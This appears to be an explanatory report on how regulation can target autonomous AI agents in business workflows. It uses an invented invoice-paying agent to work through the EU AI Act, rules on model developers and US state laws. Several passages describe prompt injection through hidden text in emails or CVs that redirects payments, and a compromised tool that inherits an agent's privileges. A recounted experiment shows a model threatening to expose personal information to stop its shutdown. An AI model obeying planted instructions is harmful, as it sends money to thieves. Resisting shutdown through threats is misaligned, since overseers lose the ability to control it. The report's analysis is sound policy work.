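# Governing autonomous AI agents in enterprise workflows: what regulation can and cannot target

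## What is an AI agent in a business workflow, and what could a rule apply to?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. Its core is a model, the trained AI that interprets inputs and chooses outputs. In most business agents of 2026, this is a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Companies place agents in workflows, the business processes that combine data, software, permissions, people and checks. Agents now screen job applicants, change code, answer customers and pay invoices, often with little human supervision.

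Lawmakers can impose duties on the companies that train the models behind AI agents, regardless of how the models are later used. Or they can leave the models unregulated and require limits and checks where agents act. The choice depends largely on whether checks in the workflow can replace rules on the model.

### An invented example: paying the timber merchant

Suppose that a large furniture maker uses an accounts-payable agent to process the 400 invoices it receives from suppliers each day. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to an order, edits supplier records when an address or bank account changes, and releases payments of up to €5,000 without human approval. A clerk must approve larger payments. Agents of this type are ordinary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes among its categories of business agent software that extracts data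 from PDFs, checks them against purchase orders, routes invoices for approval and triggers payment.

Four parties have a stake in what this agent does. The model developer trained the language model and sells access to it, mostly to customers who don't handle invoices. The system provider bought that access, added tools and instructions for accounts departments, and sells the result as a product. The deployer is the furniture maker, which connected the product to its email, order book and bank, and set the €5,000 limit. The affected supplier is a small timber merchant, which has no contract with the developer or the provider and loses out if its money goes to the wrong account.

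The timber merchant may not know that an agent handles its invoices. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found no default practice of disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of them. Providers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models and sell agents that run on them, and a furniture maker with a good software team could build its own agent.

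### From a goal to a payment

A language model on its own cannot pay anybody. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, which they call scaffolding, and by giving it tools. A tool, as Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, explain it, is a function that the agent can call to pull information from another system or push information into it. A tool call is an output that makes a tool run. One invoice might go like this:

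1. An email from the timber merchant arrives with a PDF attached. Its arrival triggers the scaffolding, which sends the model a bundle of text: the furniture maker's standing instructions, the email, and a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces a tool call to open the attachment. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the bundle: 44 oak boards, €4,400.
3. The model produces a call to the order book, which shows an order for 40 boards.
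4. Nobody programmed what happens now. The model's next output might be a query to the warehouse, a reply to the supplier or a handover to the clerk. Say that it is a search of the delivery notes, and that a note turns up for 44 boards.
5. The model produces a call to the payment tool, with an account number and an amount. The scaffolding confirms that €4,400 lies below the limit and sends the instruction to the bank.
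6. The agent stores a note that this supplier sometimes delivers more than the order states. That note becomes part of the input the next time the merchant sends an invoice.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), sorts an agent's abilities into planning, tool use and memory. It places them in a continuous loop in which the agent plans, acts, and plans again based on what its action changed.

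The model in this sequence does not interact with the bank directly. Conventional software stands between its output and the payment, and can block a call if, for example, the amount is too high or the payee's account changed yesterday. This gap between output and action makes workflow-level controls possible. It also explains why Nannini and colleagues insist that an agent is a system and not a model. When an agent runs on another company's model, EU law has two things to regulate, the system and the model, and a different company is answerable for each.

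Checks in the gap have limits, though. Software can easily detect a payment over €5,000, but it has much more trouble detecting that the delivery note was for somebody else's boards and that the model's plausible reading of the evidence was wrong.

### Scripts, chatbots and things in between

Accounts departments automated invoices with fixed scripts long before language models existed. A script might pay an invoice whenever its total equals the order total and reject everything else. The programmer chose every branch in advance, so an auditor can read the code and say what will happen to an invoice for 44 boards. The accounts-payable agent chooses its steps as it runs. This lets it deal with the four extra boards, but it also means that nobody can work out beforehand, just by reading the code, what it will do about them.

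Unlike an agent, a chatbot given the same invoice would summarise the PDF, perhaps draft a reply, and leave the clerk to pay. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly. Many assistants search the web or a database for live information, but the DRCF counts a system as an agent only when it uses what it finds to complete a task of several steps.

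Companies that sell agents draw these borders in different places. Lassiter and Bent, who found no standard definition, quote OpenAI's ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") beside Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". If the system provider had fixed the order of all six steps above and used the model only to read the PDFs, the product would probably still meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. Business products are often hybrids of this kind. Staufer and colleagues describe the typical enterprise platform as a workflow builder in which the customer lays out a sequence and the model decides how to proceed only within certain steps. The working test for their own index requires, among other things, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and the ability to change things,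 not just read them. The DRCF's definition is broader and includes agents with no language model. If a statute bases duties on the word "agent", the same disagreement will arise over what it covers.

### How much the agent does alone

Autonomy is easier to grade than agenthood. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision separate from capability, since a provider can build a very capable model into a product that requires the user's approval before every step, or a weak model into one that never requires it. They name their five levels after the role left to the user, who is the clerk in the invoice case.

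| Level | Role of the user | What the accounts-payable agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Help with single tasks, such as summarising an invoice, while the clerk runs the process |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the day's invoices with the clerk, who can edit or take over its work at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and do the matching, and ask the clerk for guidance on which discrepancies matter |
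| 4 | Approver | Work alone, and stop only when stuck or when a payment needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Match and pay everything, while the clerk can read the log and switch the agent off |

The furniture maker's agent operates at different levels depending on the invoice. The clerk is an approver for a €12,000 invoice and an observer for a €4,400 one. If most invoices fall under the €5,000 limit, she watches far more payments than she approves, and 400 payments just below the limit in one day would total nearly €2 million. A rule requiring providers to declare a single level per product would not capture this variation.

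Autonomy also doesn't measure how much an agent can affect. Feng and colleagues call this agency and tie it to the agent's tools, so an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency. Safin and Balta (2026) give agency its own scale in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. The lowest level is a model that works only on the text it is given, followed by safe local tools, read-only access, and changes that are easy to reverse. The highest level is changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and updates to authoritative records, which would include a supplier's bank details.

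Safin and Balta argue that designers should trade agency off against autonomy, so that an agent can do less when people have less chance to correct its errors. Their account is qualitative and includes no measurements, but it fits the accounts-payable agent fairly well. For small payments, the agent has the highest level of both agency and autonomy, the combination that faces the highest barriers to deployment in their chart. The spending limit is the main reason this arrangement is tolerable.

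Enterprise agent products allow a good deal more autonomy than most customers seem to have switched on, and a customer can close that gap by changing a setting. Staufer and colleagues found that agents on enterprise platforms, once deployed, often run at autonomy levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a database change with no person involved during the task. They name six products for which this holds. They read documentation and recorded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. The DRCF regulators were describing common practice when they judged in March 2026 that most deployments still needed close supervision and handled a limited number of steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

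An agent that has both reach and freedom can be exposed to what computer security specialists call prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and these make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a forged email to the furniture maker might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the timber merchant's bank details before paying.

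Least privilege is the principle that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. For example, an agent matching invoices to orders could read the order book but could not edit bank details.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly with US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber-security agencies, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The furniture maker has arguably already gone against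 that advice, because its agent can send money.

### How many firms use agents, and for what

Official statistics are the most reliable source on business use of AI, but they contain little about agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026, as did 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, reports that 66% of the firms using AI use it solely to augment tasks, which sounds more like assistants than agents. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and that only a tenth of those used it extensively. The ONS's list of technologies ranges from language models to robotics but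 has no category for agents.

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that about 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in ninety. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the market has changed since. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents they studied had appeared, or gained major agentic features, during 2024 and 2025.

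Surveys of managers produce much larger numbers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge-led study with partners including the International Monetary Fund, found that 52% of surveyed financial firms were adopting agentic AI, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

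Some of the gap between one in ninety and 40% is real growth, and some comes from differences in who was surveyed. The ONS says that surveys of senior executives put AI use at 71% of UK firms, about twice its own figure, partly because executives answer for the whole company and samples differ in the size of firm they include. The same presumably applies to surveys about agents, and McKinsey also has a commercial interest because it sells advice on adopting them. The adoption figures are less reliable than the pattern they show, which is that large firms are well ahead and their lead is growing.

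Paying suppliers is not yet a typical job for an agent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the McKinsey survey, reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering, and 5% in strategy and corporate finance, the nearest category to accounts payable. Financial firms may be further along in automating office processes. Garvey and colleagues found that 79% of them were at least piloting AI of some kind for this purpose, and the DRCF cites the insurer Allianz, which uses seven specialised agents together on a single claim for spoiled food.

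### Five places to attach a rule

Suppose the forged email works, and the agent replaces the timber merchant's bank details and pays €4,400 to a thief. A lawmaker who wanted to prevent this, or to remedy the harm afterwards, could target five things.

- A rule on the model could require its developer to measure, before release, how often the model follows instructions hidden in documents, and to bring the rate down. The duty would apply whether the model later reads invoices or hospital letters.
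- A rule on the product could require the system provider to ship it with edits to bank details switched off until the customer turns them on.
- A rule on the workflow could forbid payment to a newly changed account until a person has confirmed the change with the supplier by telephone. It would bind the furniture maker whichever model or product it had bought.
- A rule on the firm could require the furniture maker to name a director who answers for outgoing payments, and to report serious failures, whether a clerk or an agent made them.
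- A rule on the resulting harm could leave all these choices to the companies and simply make the furniture maker pay the timber merchant again.

The options overlap in practice. The furniture maker can cap payments only if the provider built a cap into the product, and a duty to pay twice will probably lead it to telephone suppliers even if no law requires the calls. The options differ more in timing. A developer would have to test the agent before the furniture maker bought it, while a rule on harm takes effect only after the money has gone and someone has noticed.

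They also differ in how many companies a regulator has to deal with. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Among the financial firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed, 76% used OpenAI as a provider. A duty on a handful of developers would therefore reach most agents in use, whereas a duty on workflows would have to reach every deployer separately, including those with no compliance department.

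The customer, however, knows its own business better than the platform or the model developer does. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as the joint product of a platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see the other's contribution. The platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Unlike the model developer, which has never heard of the timber merchant, the furniture maker knows that the merchant has banked at the same branch for twenty years and would find a sudden change of account odd.

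## Can a law define agents and approve them before use?

The furniture maker can use its knowledge of its suppliers only once the agent is at work. A lawmaker could step in earlier by defining which agents are dangerous and keeping them off the market until they pass a check. The most prominent attempt is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It uses procedures from the product-safety law that also governs toys and pressure vessels. A company must show that a risky product meets the legal requirements before selling it, and a big enough change to the product requires a new assessment.

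### A law that covers agents without naming them

The Act does not define "agent". Article 3(1) defines a much wider class, the AI system, as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The accounts-payable agent easily qualifies, since it infers from an email which tool to call and its output moves money. The European Commission gives the same reading in its help-desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

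Because the law is this broad, no duty depends on which products count as agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic can disagree about that. A company cannot escape the Act by calling its agent an assistant. A fixed script that pays an invoice whenever two totals match probably falls outside the Act, since it infers nothing.

An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus added the phrase "agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. A new annex lists codes for the types of AI that outside assessment bodies may examine and puts agentic AI under "emerging" technologies. The code places no duty on anyone who sells or uses an agent.

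Because Article 3(1) covers so many systems, most of the Act's duties depend on whether a system is also high-risk under Article 6. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which matters more for office work. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it.

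Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this second test depends only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Autonomy is not a factor, so adding or removing a human reviewer does not change the result. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but only once they have qualified as high-risk on other grounds.

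### From paying invoices to screening applicants

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They argue that these facts determine which laws apply, and that the agent's architecture is of little use for this because most agents share the same one. The table applies their method to the furniture maker's agent before and after the company gives it job applications to read.

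| | Paying invoices | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| External actions | Edits supplier records, emails suppliers, releases payments | Ranks applicants, emails rejections, books interviews |
| Data | Orders, invoices, names, bank details | CVs, job histories, interview answers |
| Connected systems | Email, order book, bank | Email, calendar, applicant database |
| People affected | Suppliers and their staff | Applicants |
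| AI Act class | Normally not high-risk | High-risk |
| Other duties | Data protection; disclosure when it deals with people | The same, plus data-protection limits on automated decisions |

Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list. The nearest entry is probably the scoring of people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that assesses only companies falls outside that entry, but one that assessed suppliers' personal finances before the furniture maker paid them an advance would fall within it. The employment area is easier to overlook, because it also covers access to self-employment. An agent can compare tenders without becoming high-risk, even when a sole trader wrote one of them, but it can become high-risk if it starts assessing the trader. If the timber merchant were a sole trader and the accounts-payable agent gained a feature that recommends which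 suppliers to drop as unreliable, the provider would have to review the classification.

Without such a feature, an agent that could send out nearly €2 million a day in small payments is not subject to the Act's strictest duties. Other rules still apply. The EU's data protection law (GDPR) covers the names and bank details, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have also applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content, which may help a merchant who gets an email from one. But Nannini and colleagues find that no pre-sale rule requires agents to avoid harming people in normal operation if they are outside the high-risk class and not built into a physical product. This gap is partly deliberate, because the high-risk rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a supplier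 who loses €4,400 can at least ask for it again.

The furniture maker now moves the agent to its personnel office, where it reads CVs instead of invoices, compares them with a job description instead of an order, and ranks the applicants. The model, the scaffolding and most of the tools are the same. But point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates, and the Commission interprets it broadly in its draft. An agent is covered if its ranking or shortlist appreciably influences the process, even when recruiters are free to ignore it.

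The Act has an exemption for listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. A system that converts all CVs to one file format would qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, partly because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as likely performance at work. The provider also cannot split the agent into harmless-looking tools and claim the exemption for each, because the draft treats linked components that serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

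For agents, the draft may go further than the Commission intended. One paragraph extends the rule on linked components to agentic systems if their components together serve a high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, denies the exemption to any component of an agentic system, without that condition. On that literal reading, an agent that only sorted applications by type of degree could be high-risk because of how it was built, even though the law is supposed to apply regardless of architecture.

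Once the screening agent is high-risk, its provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and complete a "conformity assessment". For hiring systems, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself, so no outside body approves the product before use. Public authorities can investigate later and order the product off the market.

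### What is a general-purpose agent for?

Classification was fairly easy in both cases because the agent had one job, but many agents have more than one. A platform might offer an agent that handles "any office task", and the provider may never learn that one customer uses it for invoices and another for CVs.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider's own descriptions therefore determine how its agent is classified. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that it was unsettled for some time whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by writing that its agent was not for hiring, or whether authorities could look at how customers actually used it.

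Under the European Commission's draft, a bare disclaimer is not enough to exclude high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Any exclusion must be clear and concrete, and it must match across the contract, the manual and the marketing. A line in the terms of service does not help if the advertising shows the agent ranking applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It says the bar for avoiding that presumption could be high, since many providers already advertise uses in recruitment and other Annex III areas.

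This reading does not fit easily with the text of the Act. Article 3(12) ties intended purpose to the provider's description, and Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. The draft guidelines, however, apply the presumption particularly where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. A capable general-purpose agent can feasibly attempt most office jobs on the Annex III list, so its intended purpose would expand as the underlying model improved, even if the provider's description stayed the same. A provider could argue in court that this conflicts with the Act, and the guidelines would not bind the judges.

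The draft guidelines may also change. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still listed the guidelines as a draft after the July amendments.

Businesses need the guidance. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI could not clearly classify nearly 40% of the 106 business uses of AI it examined. That study predates both the final Act and the draft guidelines, whose worked examples would presumably settle many of the doubtful cases. It also predates the spread of agents that can move from one use to another, so a new study might not find a much lower share.

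### How a customer becomes a provider

Suppose that the platform's provider excludes hiring in all its materials, from the manual to the advertisements, but the furniture maker gives the agent a new standing instruction to rank applicants. Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The furniture maker would then have to document how the agent works, test it and vouch for its compliance, even though it has never trained a model.

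Article 25 already moved responsibility from the original provider to its successor in this way before the Digital Omnibus. The amended version, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, specifies that the original provider must give its successor technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An original provider that fails to cooperate can now be fined.

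The duty to help does not apply to an original provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The platform's provider has specified this, in the same wording that keeps its product out of the high-risk class. The furniture maker therefore has a provider's obligations but no right under that paragraph to the information it needs to meet them. A separate paragraph requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on what information and access they will share, but a supplier that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

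The exception is defensible. A provider that honestly forbids a use should not have to subsidise customers who break the contract, and the threat of becoming a provider may persuade the furniture maker to buy a proper hiring product. But the threat works only if the furniture maker knows about Article 25. A personnel manager could change the agent's purpose without any programming, just by pasting in a folder of CVs, perhaps without telling anyone who has read the terms. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on when such changes count under Article 25.

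### Testing an agent before it has a workplace

If a provider instead sells a dedicated hiring agent and accepts all the duties, Article 15 requires it to design the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The provider must also state the accuracy figures in the instructions.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency are poorly suited to assessing agents. An accuracy score requires a right answer, and many tasks people give to agents have none. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. Assessors usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so a stable accuracy score means little when the score itself means little.

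This objection is weaker than it looks for much office work. A provider could test an accounts-payable agent on ten thousand old invoices and measure how often it matches them to the correct orders. Hiring has no comparable set of correct answers, but that problem comes from the task and applies equally to an ordinary scoring program. Unlike such a program, an agent also chooses how to do the task. Two runs might reach the same shortlist, one by reading the CVs and the other by searching for the applicants online, and a score for the shortlist would not distinguish them.

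A harder problem is that agents are tested somewhere other than the customer's office. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found products that the staff wanted but lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, a version with a better model and a second agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote, and journalists may be unusually motivated customers. Still, a good result in one workplace predicted very little about the next, and a conformity assessment depends on such predictions for every buyer.

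Robustness, the ability to cope with errors and changing conditions, is in their view the part of Article 15 that suits agents best. But the Act treats it rather narrowly, mostly as a matter of backups, fail-safe plans and the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system that keeps learning. A backup that takes over when a component breaks would not help with a hiring agent that runs without a fault but favours applicants who reply within the hour because that fills interview slots fastest.

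Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to keep identifying and managing risks for as long as the system is in use, not only before its release. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a partial remedy. The requirement covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information, which leaves out much of what happens between an agent and the people it deals with.

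### When the agent changes after the test

An agent's behaviour can drift after it passes its assessment because of stored memories, new tools, new data or an update to the underlying model. EU product law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

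Nannini and colleagues sort changes in an agent's behaviour into three groups, and the hiring agent could show all of them. It might choose between a CV reader and a calendar from a documented list of tools. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, it does not count as a modification under the law. The agent might also retrain itself on the furniture maker's past hiring decisions. This could well be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered such learning.

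Emergent drift is the hard case. Suppose the agent stores a short note whenever a manager turns down someone on its shortlist. After six months it has 300 notes and has begun to rank people with career breaks lower, although nobody has changed the software or the model. The provider certainly foresaw that the agent would take notes, since it built the feature, but it did not foresee this preference. Whether it foresaw the change depends on how specifically one describes the change, and Article 3(23) does not settle how specific that description must be.

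The older product rules don't help either. The Commission's general guide to them includes a test for software changes, and one criterion is whether the altered product has been put on the market or into service. The drafters had discrete updates in mind, but the furniture maker bought its hiring agent once, and the agent received no update. Nannini and colleagues regard the mismatch between a law of discrete events and a product that changes continuously as the deepest tension in the framework.

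They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot comply with the Act. If a provider cannot detect when its agent has left the range of behaviour the provider assessed, it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, logging or oversight. In April 2026, they described these requirements as already binding. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them, so the conclusion is now a forecast about what providers will be able to sell once the requirements apply.

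The word "untraceable" matters because a provider could make the drift traceable. It could keep dated copies of the agent's memory, tool list and policies, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment results, and reassess it when the difference passed a set threshold. Nannini and colleagues propose roughly this as a minimum. More drastically, the provider could fix the model version and switch off memory between sessions. The hiring agent would then be easier to certify but somewhat worse at its job, because it could no longer learn that the workshop manager always wants to see a portfolio. Their argument therefore rules out one type of design, although customers like that type. The argument also depends on someone being able to measure the drift, and they say that validated methods for evaluating groups of cooperating agents barely exist.

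### Is the product the right thing to regulate?

Gardhouse and colleagues think such problems come from the Act's basic design, not just its drafting. In their account, the Act is built around artefacts, on the assumption that a risk belongs to a particular model or system, that someone can assess it at a fixed moment, and that the responsible parties are known in advance. An agent's risks also come from its surroundings, including the tools it can reach and the permissions it holds. They want regulators to look at those surroundings and at the contract, liability and financial law that already governs them. They also note that some of the tools an agent depends on come from companies that are neither model developers nor system providers, and that the Act imposes few duties on these companies.

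Nannini and colleagues are more willing to work with the law as it is. They consider the absence of a category for agents deliberate and sensible, because a law written around functions doesn't need amending whenever engineers change their designs. The agent's move from invoices to CVs supports this view. Its actions and the people it affected changed, and much heavier duties applied at once without new legislation.

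A different change supports Gardhouse and colleagues. If the furniture maker kept the agent in accounts but raised its limit for unapproved payments from €5,000 to €500,000, a single forged email could cost a hundred times as much, yet the agent's class under the Act would not change. Classification under Annex III depends on the kind of task an agent has, and hardly at all on how much it may do unsupervised.

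The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most entries in the inventory are facts about a workplace. The provider can list the actions its agent can take, but the furniture maker decides which bank account to connect, who may edit supplier records and whether payments need a second signature. For a narrow product, the provider's list will closely match the customer's actual setup, so an assessment before sale can be useful. For a general-purpose platform, the two may have little in common. The inventory is a good method, but on a platform much of it can be completed only by the deployer, to whom the Act gives comparatively light duties.

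Both papers rest on legal analysis, and no provider has yet had to take a hiring agent through the high-risk regime. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III duties. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the Digital Omnibus, they now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons for the delay included late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies.

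Those harmonised standards turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures that an engineer can follow. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues reported that in April 2026 only one of the seven main standards, the one on quality management, had been through public consultation. The other six, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still working drafts, and the risk-management draft had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

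The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on sale before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. A provider could sell the hiring agent to the furniture maker in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and argue that the duties never apply, while the agent keeps adding to its notes about applicants.

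## What can rules on the model and its developer reach?

The furniture maker's invoice agent and hiring agent run on the same model. Suppose this model readily follows instructions hidden in documents. A thief could exploit the flaw with a forged invoice, and a job applicant could do so with a line of white text in a CV. The EU's product rules treat the two agents very differently because their tasks differ, but a rule on the model would deal with the flaw once for both, before anyone had built either agent.

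### Why a regulator might start with the developer

A handful of developers supply the models behind most agents, so a regulator would have few companies to supervise. Corrections also spread easily, because when a developer retrains its model, an accounts department and a hospital both get the change with the next update, even if neither employs anyone who understands it.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that it is more efficient for the developer to stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. The developer can do this more reliably than dozens of agent companies can, each with its own overlapping filter.

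Some traits also form during training, and customers cannot change them. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the model Claude had a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. When it learned from them that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The furniture maker could remove the means of blackmail by keeping its agent away from personal emails, but it rents the model and cannot retrain it to remove the inclination.

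A mistake at the model level can do harm everywhere the model is used. If a developer trained its model to refuse every emailed request to change a supplier's bank account, forged requests would fail, but so would honest ones from suppliers that had moved banks.

### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and work inside many products. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

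The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose effects could spread widely through the products built on them. It presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

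A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into a procedure, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks its model might pose. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
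2. It tests the model for these risks under conditions that bring out what the model can do in practice. Testers have to attach tools and scaffolding and watch the model pursue a goal through a series of actions, since single questions would reveal little about an agent.
3. It combines the results with risk scenarios, estimates of harm, incident reports and user feedback. Independent outside evaluators have an important role.
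4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities and a safety margin for errors in the tests and later gains in ability. If the risk is too high, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The second step fits agents better than any of the Act's rules on accuracy. The fourth step gives the provider a lot of discretion, because the provider defines the tiers and later judges itself against them, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge the result.

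The theft of a €4,400 payment is not one of the four compulsory risks. The Code also asks providers to look for other risks, but these must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A single timber merchant's loss would not qualify, but the model's weakness might if thieves used one hidden instruction to rob thousands of accounts departments in the same week.

### Three American state laws

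In the United States, the comparable laws are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, began as a narrower bill. Senator Scott Wiener expanded it after a working group convened by the governor recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and others, explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, so that officials can check their claims and lawmakers can use what officials learn to write later laws.

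| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
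| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

A first violation of New York's RAISE Act carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to impose an audit duty of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

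California's law sets no minimum level of safety. A large developer can comply by publishing a modest framework and following it, as long as it makes no materially false statements about the risks. The audits in Illinois should at least give outsiders a regular look at a developer's practices. California may go further. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

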